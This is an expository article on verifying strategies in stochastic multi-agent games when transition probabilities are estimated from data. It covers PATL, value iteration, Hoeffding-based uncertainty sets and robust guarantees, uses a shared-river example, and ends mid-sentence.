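# Verifying strategies in stochastic multi-agent systems whose transition probabilities are estimated from data

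## Strategic properties and how they are checked when the probabilities are known

Model checking is an automated way of checking whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. An engineer supplies the model, which lists the system's possible states and the transitions between them, and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program then examines the model and answers yes or no. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, model checking covers every run the model allows.

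Probabilistic model checking does the same for systems that involve chance, with requirements such as "the vehicle stops safely with probability at least 0.99". When several agents act in the same environment, the requirement must also include an assumption about how the others behave, usually the worst case. A typical guarantee is that a drone can reach its target with probability at least 95% whatever the other aircraft do. Such a guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model, which are usually estimated from data. To understand how small errors in these probabilities affect the guarantee, one first needs to know how it is derived when they are exact.

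### A model with several agents

A stochastic multi-agent system is a finite set of states in which several agents choose actions and chance then picks the next state. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, use a river as their running example. Two companies, here called A and B, share it. At every step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated, and the water quality is low, normal or high. The next quality depends on the present one and on what both companies do:

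| Quality now | Both treat | One treats, one discharges | Both discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | normal | low 0.75, normal 0.25 | low |
| Normal | high | high 0.5, low 0.5 | low |
| High | high | high 0.75, normal 0.25 | normal |

A joint action consists of one action for each agent, all chosen in the same step, such as "A treats, B discharges". For each state and joint action, the model has a probability distribution over next states. States also have labels, here *low* and *high*, that requirements can refer to.

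A strategy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action, possibly at random, based on what the agent has observed so far. "Treat whenever the water is low" is a memoryless strategy, because it depends only on the present state. "Discharge only after three steps of high water" needs memory, and "toss a coin every time" is randomised. Once every agent has a strategy, the system becomes a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone, and any event has a definite probability.

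Company A does not know how chance will turn out. If it treats normal water while B discharges, the water quality has two possible outcomes, and the model gives the probability of each. A also does not know what B will do. B chooses freely, so the model gives no probabilities for its actions, and a model checker has to allow for all of them. Finally, A may not know the transition probabilities themselves. The table may list 0.5 when the true figure is 0.46. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the model as opposed to randomness inside it. The standard methods handle chance and opponents but take the probabilities as given. They also mostly assume that every agent sees the full state. With partial observation and unlimited memory, the question becomes undecidable, so no algorithm answers it in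 every case.

### Turns and simultaneous moves

With a single agent, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). With several, it is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The type of game depends on what each agent knows when it chooses. In a turn-based game, one agent moves in each state, and the others see the result before they act. In a concurrent game, the agents move at the same time without seeing each other's current choice. The river example is a concurrent game.

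*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) describes a small game in which the difference changes the answer. A player hides behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by the opponent, who has one snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws. The player gets home by running while the opponent waits, or by hiding while the opponent throws, because the snowball is then gone. The player loses by running while the opponent throws. If the player hides and the opponent waits, the round repeats.

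Suppose first that there is only one round. The player's chance of getting home is then:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player hides | 0 | 1 |
| Player runs | 1 | 0 |

For any fixed choice the player makes, the opponent has a reply that reduces the player's probability of getting home to 0. If the player chooses by tossing a fair coin, that probability is 0.5 against either reply. The value of this game, the best probability the player can guarantee against all opposing strategies, is therefore 0.5, and only a randomised strategy achieves it. If the two moved in turn, the value would be 0 with the player moving first and 1 with the opponent moving first, and neither would need to randomise.

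Finite turn-based games in which one side wants to reach a target always have an optimal strategy that is both deterministic and memoryless. Concurrent games may have no optimal strategy. With unlimited rounds, the snowball player who runs with a small probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, so the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If the player never runs, the opponent waits forever, and if the player runs with positive probability in some round, the opponent can throw in that round.

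Choosing the wrong kind of game also distorts practical results. Parker (2024), in *PRISM-games*, describes a model of two investors and a market that may bar them from investing. In the turn-based version, the market reacts to decisions it could not have seen in reality, so the investors' guaranteed profit is too low. The concurrent version removes the market's advantage.

### Stating what a coalition can enforce

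A coalition is the group of agents whose ability one wants to check. Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) is a language for writing down such abilities. Its central construct consists of a coalition in double angle brackets, a probability bound, and a temporal goal. For the river one might write

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [ X high ]

where X stands for "in the next step". Read aloud: company A has a strategy such that, whatever company B does, the water is high in the next step with probability at least 0.5. The order of the two halves matters. A has to fix one strategy first, and that strategy must then work against everything B could do.

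Parker gives an example with robots:

⟨⟨r1, r3⟩⟩ P>0.99 [ F≤10 (goal1 ∨ goal3) ]

Robots 1 and 3 together can ensure, with probability above 0.99 and regardless of all other robots, that they reach one of the two goals within ten steps. F means "at some point". A third operator, U for "until", combines a goal with a condition to keep up along the way. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use it for a robot under partial human control:

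⟨⟨human⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [ ¬crash U target ]

The human operator can ensure, with probability at least 0.6, that the robot reaches its target without crashing first, no matter how the robot carries out its instructions.

The probability bound applies to the whole run, not to each step. If the river is high and A treats while B discharges at every step, the water stays high for one step with probability 0.75, for four steps with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, and forever with probability 0. A different property would require that A can keep the risk of leaving the good region below some limit at each step. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* that PATL cannot express this property, and they propose another logic that can.

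### From the inside of a formula outwards

PATL formulas can contain other PATL formulas. A model checker starts with the innermost formula, finds all the states where it is true, and marks those states with a new label. When it checks the enclosing formula, it treats that label as a basic fact about a state, like *high*. It repeats this process until it has found the states where the outermost formula is true.

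Each step of this process is a game between two players, one choosing for the whole coalition and the other for all the remaining agents. Merging the agents this way is somewhat pessimistic, because it treats those outside the coalition as one united opponent even if they have their own aims. In the version that Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues implemented in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, the merged player may randomise over joint actions, so the members of a coalition in effect share a source of randomness.

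For a goal about the next step, the game is a single table. Take ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [ X high ] with the water at normal. The entries are the probabilities that the water is high one step later:

| | B treats | B discharges |
|---|---|---|
| A treats | 1 | 0.5 |
| A discharges | 0.5 | 0 |

If A treats, the worst B can do is discharge, which leaves 0.5. If A discharges, the worst case is 0. Mixing the two does not help, because if A treats with probability p and B discharges, A gets only p/2. So the most A can guarantee is 0.5, by treating, and the formula is true. The table is symmetric, so B alone can also guarantee 0.5, and the two together can guarantee 1.

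Randomisation plays no role in this table, but in general it does, so a model checker needs a method that covers both cases. By the minimax theorem, if both players may randomise, every finite table of this kind has a value that the row player can guarantee and the column player can prevent the row player from exceeding. A linear program finds this value by maximising v subject to v ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢⱼ for every column j, where zᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and pᵢ is the probability of playing row i. The pᵢ must be non-negative and sum to 1.

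A nested formula shows the labelling at work. Consider

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.75 [ X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [ X high ] ]

The inner formula is true at normal, as just computed, and also at high, where A can guarantee a probability of 0.75 by treating. It is false at low, because the water cannot go from low to high in one step. The checker marks normal and high, then evaluates the outer formula. From high, every joint action leads to a marked state, so A can guarantee a probability of 1. A can guarantee only 0.5 from normal and 0.25 from low, so the whole formula is true only at high.

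Goals without a time limit need one more idea. Let v(s) be the highest probability with which the coalition can guarantee reaching a target from state s. In a target state v(s) = 1. In every other state the value has to agree with the values one step later:

v(s) = max over α, min over b, of Σₐ α(a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a, b) · v(s′)

Here α is a probability distribution over the coalition's actions a, b is an action of the opponents, and p(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving to s′. This is the Bellman equation for reachability, and its right-hand side is again the value of a table whose entries are expected future values. In a turn-based game, the right-hand side reduces to a maximum in the coalition's states and a minimum in the opponents' states. If the equation has several solutions, the least one is correct.

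Model checkers usually solve this equation by value iteration. They start with 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else, then apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the values are the probabilities of reaching the target within k steps. Suppose A alone wants the water to be high at some point. Starting from normal, the successive values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5625 and about 0.609, and they approach 1. If A always treats, low water always has some chance of recovering and normal water always has some chance of becoming high, so the water eventually becomes high with probability 1. This would hold if 0.25 and 0.5 were replaced by any other non-zero chances, but the probability of high water at the next step depends on the exact values.

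The snowball game shows that the method can be inaccurate. If the player's value with k rounds left is v, the value with one more round is 1/(2 − v). This gives the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approaches 1 slowly but never reaches it. A common rule is to stop when the values from two successive rounds differ by less than a small threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the computation would stop after about a thousand rounds at roughly 0.999, so the error would be about a thousand times the threshold. Analysing the game graph beforehand can identify states with value exactly 0 or 1, which would help here but not with values in between. Parker lists accuracy among the open problems of the field.

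Checking "at least r" is also difficult when the value is exactly r, as in the river example. Chen and Lu's PATL model-checking algorithm, in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*, treats "at least r" as "more than r", because in concurrent games the coalition may be able to approach the value but not reach it. The algorithm would therefore reject the river formula about the next step, although treating the water achieves exactly 0.5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compare the value with the bound. Their test would accept "the player gets home with probability at least 1" in the snowball game, although no strategy achieves it. The two conventions give the same answer whenever the value differs from the bound.

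### Where the logic and the software came from

PATL is a probabilistic extension of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which has coalitions but no probabilities. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) developed ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* for systems whose components interact with an environment they do not control. Checking an ATL formula takes time linear in the size of the game and the length of the formula. In 2007, Chen and Lu added probability bounds, modelled on an existing logic for single-agent systems. Their work was theoretical and did not include a tool.

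Chen, Forejt and colleagues built the checker for turn-based games that became PRISM-games on top of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. Their paper, *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, also extended PATL with rewards, so that properties could cover expected time, energy or cost. In 2018, Kwiatkowska and colleagues added concurrent games by implementing the table-solving method described above. Algorithms for such games had existed for years, but without software that people could apply to real cases. A journal version, *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2021), added equilibria for agents whose goals differ but are not directly opposed.

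Simultaneous moves still require a lot of computation, because the checker has to solve a linear program for every state in every round. In 2024 Parker described turn-based games with ten million states as easily solvable, but said PRISM-games could solve concurrent games of about three million states. The latest extension, by He and Parker (2026), drops the assumption that the transition probabilities are exact.

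That assumption is hard to defend for most systems of practical interest. He and Parker note that a model's probabilities may be off because of simplification, modelling errors, noise, or learning from limited data. Berthon and colleagues make a similar point with weather centres, which often publish different chances of rain for the same place and time. In the river example, the 0.5 would most likely come from a record of how often normal water improved when only one company treated its waste. Fifty improvements in a hundred such steps would give an estimate of 0.5, but a true probability of 0.47 could easily produce the same record. In that case, neither company alone can enforce what the model checker has just proved.

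## From observed transitions to a set of possible models

The nominal model uses observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. The river improved in 50 of 100 steps, so its nominal probability of improvement is 0.5. The same data support a weaker but safer claim, that the true probability lies in some interval around 0.5. Finding such intervals for every state and joint action gives an uncertainty set, the set of transition probabilities that remain possible given the data.

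### The width of one interval

Let n be the number of times the agents played a given joint action in a given state, and k the number of times a particular next state followed. The estimate is p̂ = k/n. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the chance that this estimate exceeds the true probability p by c or more:

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ e^(−2nc²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error probability δ_T and solving for c gives

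c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) )

So p is at least p̂ − c with probability at least 1 − δ_T. The formula holds for any p and any n, however small.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, give the example of an action that leads to a target or a dead end with probability 0.5 each. In five samples, the action reaches the target once and the dead end four times. At δ_T = 0.1 the width c is about 0.48, so the lower bounds are 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end. Both bounds are correct, since they are below 0.5, even though the sample was misleading. With 500 samples, a hundred times as many, the width falls by a factor of ten to about 0.048.

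A two-sided interval has to allow for errors in both directions. Each direction gets half of the error probability, so ln(1/δ_T) becomes ln(2/δ_T). For the river record and an error probability of 0.05, c is about 0.136 and the interval runs from 0.364 to 0.636. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) uses an action with two outcomes, recorded 210 and 790 times. At the same error probability, these counts give 0.21 ± 0.043 and 0.79 ± 0.043.

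### Dividing the error probability

A model has many transitions, and the interval for each one may miss the true probability. If 100 intervals each miss with probability 0.1, ten will miss on average. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Giving each of m transitions an error probability of δ/m therefore keeps the probability of any miss to at most δ. The bound holds even if the misses depend on one another.

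The division widens the intervals, but slowly, because δ_T enters the formula through a logarithm. For δ = 0.1 and 500 samples of each transition:

| Transitions | δ_T | Width c | Samples needed for c ≈ 0.048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.107 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.127 | 3,500 |

Going from one transition to a million multiplies the number of samples needed per transition by seven. The total number of samples grows far more, because there are a million transitions to sample.

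The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every interval contains its true probability. The guarantee assumes the amount of data was fixed in advance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking the interval after every sample and stopping once it looks narrow enough produces wrong results more often than δ allows. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) therefore also divides the error probability among sample counts. The interval after n samples gets a share of 1/(n(n+1)), and these shares never add up to more than 1, however long sampling continues.

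### Bounding a whole distribution at once

Separate intervals ignore the fact that the probabilities of all next states sum to 1. The alternative is to bound the L1 distance between the true and the estimated distribution, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. Weissman's inequality gives such a bound. If m next states are possible, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ √( (2/n) · ln((2^m − 2)/δ) )

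The term 2^m − 2 is the number of subsets of the next states, excluding the empty set and the full set. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such subset, so the inequality amounts to Hoeffding's bound applied to all these subsets at once.

Consider an action with ten next states, each seen 50 times in 500 samples, and a total error probability of 0.1 for the action. Separate intervals allow each estimated probability to be off by 0.073. Weissman's inequality, which bounds the L1 error, allows 0.096, but the same limit applies to the total probability of any group of next states. If five of the ten next states are safe, the estimated probability of ending up safe is 0.5. With separate intervals, all five estimates could be too high by 0.073, so the guaranteed probability is only 0.14, compared with 0.40 under the L1 bound.

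With two next states, the two methods give the same interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, still prefer to estimate each transition separately. Weissman's bound widens as the number of next states grows, so they advise rewriting the model until every action has only two. Hoeffding's inequality can then be replaced with a sharper method for estimating a single probability.

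He and Parker use the L1 bound for concurrent games, with the number of all states in place of m. This is safe but can be very wide. At δ = 0.1, an action with two possible next states and 500 samples in a 60-state game would get ±0.21, when ±0.055 would be enough. They assume that the support (the set of transitions with probability above zero) is known, so they could use the action's number of possible next states instead.

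Both kinds of uncertainty set are rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for each pair of state and joint action can vary independently of those for other pairs. If each transition probability has its own interval, the model is an interval game.

### Getting more out of the same samples

The standard recipe is to split δ evenly over all transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. Meggendorfer and colleagues kept the recipe's guarantee and changed the statistics around it. They then calculated how many samples each change saves on a set of benchmark models with a single agent:

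| Change | Average factor saved | Largest factor saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper interval for each transition | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| One estimate, not two, for actions with two next states | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Treating different actions' data as independent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging regions the agent can move around in freely | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Merging chains of consecutive states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these together | 1.75 | 3.09 |
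| Also using the property to be checked | 91 | 1,579 |

Most of the saving comes from not estimating probabilities that don't affect the answer. If an action leads to the target with certainty, the other actions in that state can't change the best probability of reaching the target. If an agent can keep moving among a group of states indefinitely, it can get from any of them to any other with probability 1, whatever the exact probabilities inside the group. These transitions need no samples and no share of δ.

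The table compares worst-case requirements. In a second experiment, the researchers drew actual samples for nine problems and measured how many the improved method needed to match the standard method's precision. It needed between 2 and 134 times fewer. The largest saving was on a protocol for assigning network addresses, where the improved method needed 455 samples and the standard method needed 61,140. The claim of "up to two orders of magnitude" is therefore accurate, but two of the nine problems improved only by a factor of about two.

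The sharper intervals apply to games without change. The structural shortcuts need more care, because an opponent may be able to stop the coalition from moving among a group of states. Ashok and colleagues note that in a game, staying inside such a group generally requires both players to cooperate.

The choice of sharper interval also matters. In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues recommended two, the Clopper–Pearson interval and the Wilson score interval with continuity correction. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that would make the observed count k unsurprising. Its lower end is the p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. For 50 successes in 100 at δ = 0.05, it runs from 0.398 to 0.602, compared with 0.364 to 0.636 for Hoeffding. Budde and colleagues, including Meggendorfer and both co-authors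 from 2024, later classed the Wilson interval as unsound. It falls slightly short of its stated confidence when δ is very small and p is close to 0 or 1, and dividing δ over many transitions makes each transition's share very small. Clopper–Pearson never falls short of its stated confidence and needs almost the same number of samples.

Budde and colleagues report a larger saving for a single probability. Estimating it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. The saving is smaller for whole models because Clopper–Pearson's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality shrinks as δ_T decreases.

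### What "with confidence 1 − δ" covers

The confidence level describes the procedure that turns data into an uncertainty set. If many teams collected their own data on the same river and built sets at δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the sets would exclude the true model in the long run. Each team's set either contains the true model or does not, and the team cannot tell which.

Every later verification result depends on whether the set contains the true model. If it does, whatever a model checker proves for all models in the set is true of the real system. This holds for any number of formulas, including ones chosen after seeing the data. If the data were unrepresentative and the true model lies outside the set, all the results lose their guarantee together, though some may still be true. A 95% confidence level therefore does not mean that about 5% of the verified properties are false. Similarly,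 a thousand vehicles whose controllers were verified on one data set share a single risk of losing their guarantees, and having more vehicles does not reduce it.

The confidence level is also separate from the probability inside the formula. If the transition at normal water is the only uncertain one, the Clopper–Pearson interval supports the statement

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.39 [ X high ], with confidence 0.95

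The value 0.39 refers to randomness in the river, while 0.95 refers to randomness in how the data were collected. Proving the same formula with 0.45 in place of 0.39 would take about 740 recorded steps using Hoeffding's inequality, if half of them again showed an improvement.

An analysis that assigns none of the error probability δ to transitions irrelevant to one formula gives no guarantee for a second formula that depends on those transitions. Checking both formulas requires dividing δ over all transitions that matter to either.

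### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a description of which values seemed plausible before the data were collected, and updates it using the data. It usually produces a credible interval, which contains the true value with, say, 95% probability if the prior was right. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an arbitrary system. This objection does not apply when engineers have a well-founded prior, for instance from many similar machines.

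Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a different Bayesian method that needs only a rough prior. Each transition starts with an interval, such as 0.0001 to 0.9999, and a range for how many samples that interval is worth, such as 5 to 10. If the new data are compatible with the interval, the method uses the larger number, n̄, and moves each end to

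(n̄ · old end + k) / (n̄ + n)

If the observed frequency lies outside the current interval, the method uses the smaller number, which gives the prior less weight. An interval that has narrowed around the wrong values can therefore move or widen again.

For the river's 50 improvements in 100 steps, the interval runs from 0.455 to 0.545, about a third as wide as Hoeffding's. It also converges to the true probability as data accumulate, if that probability stays the same. However, it has no stated probability of containing the true value. If the true probability is 0.5, an interval computed this way from 100 samples misses it in about 37% of cases. Collecting more data before the update makes a miss more likely, because the interval's width shrinks as 1/n while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n.

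The method still did well in experiments. Suilen and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of six single-agent problems, and in every one it was the first to find an optimal strategy. It usually predicted lower performance than the strategy achieved, as one would want, with some exceptions. This is probably because assuming the worst end of every interval at once compensates for the intervals that miss the true probability. The method is therefore useful for finding a good strategy early, but a safety case that has to state an error probability needs one of the other intervals.

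### Dependent records and changing rules

Hoeffding's and Weissman's inequalities assume independent samples from one fixed distribution, but data on a multi-agent system usually come as long runs in which each state depends on the one before. Suilen and colleagues explain that the inequalities can still apply because, in a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each time the same action is taken in the same state, the next state is a new independent sample from the same distribution, so one can cut the runs into single steps and sort them by state and action.

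The argument fails if the model's states omit something relevant. Suppose rainfall affects the river, stays the same for ten steps at a time, and does not appear in the model. In the extreme case, 500 recorded steps contain only 50 independent observations. The formula then gives a width of 0.048 at δ_T = 0.1, but the correct width is 0.15. Statistical bounds for dependent data exist, but they contain constants that describe how quickly the influence of past states fades, and these are normally unknown. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan, 2025) shows how to estimate one such constant from the data when the number of states is finite. In simulations, the resulting bound was almost as tight as one that used the true constant. The result covers prediction errors in Markov chains, so it does not yet provide uncertainty sets for games.

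A change in the probabilities themselves is a more serious problem. Suppose upstream construction lowers the river's chance of improvement from 0.5 to 0.2, and the next 100 steps contain 20 improvements. The combined record has 70 improvements in 200 steps, and Hoeffding's interval at an error probability of 0.05 runs from 0.25 to 0.45, which contains neither the old probability nor the new one. More data would only narrow the interval around a mixture of the two.

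Suilen and colleagues handle such changes by capping the number of samples that the prior interval counts for, so that old data lose influence. With the cap at the initial 5 to 10 samples, the river interval would move to about 0.21 after the second hundred steps. In their test, they swapped the probabilities of two actions partway through learning. Only their method found the optimal strategy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They excluded intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality from this test because the guarantee for those intervals loses its meaning once the distribution changes.

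### Joint actions that the log does not contain

With several agents, the amount of data needed grows with the number of joint actions. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions in every state, so a model with 100 states has 102,400 distributions to estimate. Taking 500 samples for each distribution requires about 51 million observations. Dividing δ = 0.1 over the distributions still gives a width of about 0.12, even if only one estimate is needed per distribution. Reducing the width back to 0.048 would take around 300 million observations.

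Logs from normal operation also cover different situations very unevenly. Pilots rarely fly towards each other, so a log of normal flights has few samples of what happens when they do. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) states that full data coverage is rarely possible in practice.

For a single agent, incomplete data can be good enough. If the log covers one optimal strategy, an algorithm can learn a near-optimal one from it. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that this is false for two opposed players who want to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by switching alone. Their proof uses a one-step game in which the row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

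| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | not in the log | 0.75 |

If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 and column 1, with a value of 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 and column 2, with a value of 0.75. The log is the same in both cases and contains the equilibrium of each game, so more data of the same kind cannot show which game it is.

Cui and Du show that the log has to cover the equilibrium and every joint action that results when one player deviates from it. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes these joint actions as a cross in the table, made up of the equilibrium's row and column. When two agents play against three and each agent has four actions, the table has 16 rows and 64 columns. If the equilibrium is deterministic, the cross contains only 79 of the 1,024 entries, but nobody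 knows in advance where it lies. The 2023 paper also shows that some games need less than the full cross, because data on a player's most promising deviation can replace data on all of that player's deviations.

Verification requires less than this, since a lower bound on what the coalition can enforce is often enough. A model checker can let the missing entry be anything from 0 to 1. Row 1 then guarantees 0.25, which is true in both games. In the second game the row player could have had 0.75, so the gap in the log made the bound less precise but not wrong. To certify one particular coalition strategy, the log only has to cover that strategy, but it must do so against every reply the opponents could make, including those they never tried.

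When engineers can run their own experiments, they can collect the data they lack. In He and Parker's method, a central learner directs both players towards joint actions with too few samples. The method assumes that every relevant joint action can be reached and that the learner knows which transitions are possible. It suits a simulator or a test track, but a company cannot direct its competitors' actions to fill gaps in its data.

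### Other agents as chance or as adversaries

The log also records how the other agents behaved. Suppose that company B treated its waste in 80 of 100 recorded steps with normal water. If we model B's choice as random, with an estimated probability of 0.8 of treating, we fix B's strategy and the game becomes an MDP. When A treats, the probability of high water in the next step is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9. If we instead leave B's choice open, as PATL does, A can guarantee only 0.5 by treating. Allowing for sampling error in the 80% would lower 0.9 to about 0.83 (Hoeffding, δ = 0.05), so how we model B affects the result far more here than sampling error does.

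Estimating the other agents' behaviour is more realistic than assuming the worst, since most drivers, pilots and neighbouring firms are not trying to bring about the worst outcome. A guarantee against their worst possible behaviour may also be too weak to be useful. Parker lists human decisions alongside sensor noise and actuator failure as examples of randomness in the environment, and describes a collision-avoidance model in which the pilot's response is probabilistic. Estimation also needs much less data. When the others' behaviour is averaged in, an agent with four actions has four distributions to estimate in each state instead of 1,024, and the log does not have to record the others' actions.

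However, the estimate describes how B responded to A's old strategy. If A now commits to treating its waste at every step, B may start discharging to save money. The probability of high water in the next step would then drop from 0.9 to 0.5, and no confidence interval computed from the old log allows for that change. Collecting more of the same data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An adversary can exploit this by hiding its best strategy until the data has been collected. Ashok and colleagues therefore have to assume that the opponent plays fairly during data collection, or that they can choose its actions themselves.

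Leaving B's choice open avoids the problem by separating the river's reactions from B's behaviour. How the river reacts when one company discharges does not depend on why that company discharged, so those samples stay valid when B changes its strategy. The drawbacks are the pessimism already described and the need for data on joint actions that may never have occurred.

Whether to model another agent's behaviour as chance depends on whether that agent has a reason and the means to react to the strategy being verified. This is reasonable for a pedestrian who has never heard of a car's new controller, at least until such cars become common, but not for a competitor or an attacker. One model can contain both kinds of agent.

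The analysis can also make an assumption about B that lies between these two options. If B treats its waste with probability q, A can treat its own and achieve high water in the next step with probability 0.5 + 0.5q. The adversarial result corresponds to q = 0 and the estimate to q = 0.8. An engineer who needs a probability of 0.75 can report that this requires B to treat its waste at least half the time, and a regulator can then ask whether B has any reason to keep doing so.

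## What a guarantee over many possible models says

A robust guarantee, such as the river formula with the bound 0.39, holds for every model in the uncertainty set.

Berthon and colleagues describe a version of the river in which every transition probability may be wrong by up to 0.05. When only one company treats normal water, the chance of high water lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so A alone can guarantee only 0.45 instead of 0.5. The two companies together can guarantee 0.95 instead of 1, because the margin also applies to transitions that were certain in the nominal model. High water can now drop directly to low when both companies discharge.

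How useful such a guarantee is depends on what "every model" means: whether the agent knows the true model when it picks a strategy, whether errors in different probabilities are related, and whether the probabilities can change during a run.

### One strategy for all models, or one for each

He and Parker define the robust value of a game between a coalition and its opponents as

sup over σ, inf over τ, inf over P, of Pr(goal | σ, τ, P)

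Here σ is the coalition's strategy, τ is the opponents' strategy, and P is a choice of transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. "Sup" and "inf" mean the maximum and the minimum, except that the players may only be able to approach them. The coalition has to fix σ without knowing P. For a probability bound r, the corresponding requirement is

∃σ ∀τ ∀P: Pr(goal | σ, τ, P) ≥ r

so one strategy must work against all opponents in all models.

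Berthon and colleagues instead require the PATL formula to be true in each possible model. The formula itself only states that a suitable strategy exists, so the order becomes

∀P ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(goal | σ, τ, P) ≥ r

and the coalition may use a different strategy in each model. Their introduction speaks of strategies that ensure a specification despite perturbations, which suggests a single strategy, but their definition does not require one.

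A strategy that works in all models also works in each of them, so He and Parker's requirement implies the other. The converse is false. Suppose an agent has one attempt at a task. Action a succeeds with probability x and action b with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Choice | x = 0.4 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
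| Action b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better action, if the agent knows x | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

For every x, some action succeeds with probability at least 0.5, so the claim "the agent can succeed with probability at least 0.5" is true in every model. However, no single deterministic choice guarantees more than 0.4 across all models. This matters for two of Berthon and colleagues' three main results on PATL, because those two assume deterministic strategies for the coalition.

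Tossing a fair coin closes the gap, because 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) is 0.5 whatever x is. More generally, Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the two orders give the same value for a single agent that may randomise, if different states' probabilities vary independently and the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two models in it. A similar theorem by He and Parker covers zero-sum interval games. Without convexity, the two values can differ. If x can only be 0.4 or 0.6, as when two rival models fit the data, each model has an action that achieves 0.6, but no single strategy guarantees more than 0.5.

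Randomising is not always acceptable, however. Grand-Clément gives the example of medicine, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners why a patient's treatment is chosen at random. With deterministic strategies, it matters which of the two guarantees an engineer has proved.

Whether to require one strategy that works for all models or a strategy for each model depends on what the agent will know when it acts. A manufacturer that installs the same controller in thousands of vehicles, without measuring the friction of each road, needs one strategy for all models. If technicians measure the unknown parameter at every site and then load the matching strategy, a strategy for each model is enough.

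*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) contrasts robust verification with parameter synthesis. In parameter synthesis, the unknown is a parameter the designer can set, such as the failure rate of a component to be bought, and the task is to find one value for which the requirement holds under all strategies.

The example with actions a and b depends on the two success probabilities adding up to 1. If each can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 independently of the other, both may be 0.4. No strategy can then guarantee more than 0.4, even one chosen with full knowledge of the model.

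### Probabilities with a common cause

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the others. In a weaker form, called s-rectangular, the probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on one another, but different states remain independent. The set in which actions a and b share x is s-rectangular. If one unknown quantity affects several states, the set is not rectangular in either sense.

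Berthon and colleagues give the river such a shared quantity, a parameter x between 0 and 0.25. When only one company treats its waste, normal water becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high water stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The parameter x could represent the river's speed, if a faster river both recovers and deteriorates more quickly.

Suppose the water is normal, company A treats its waste at every step, and B does its worst by always discharging. The probability that the water is high after both of the next two steps is

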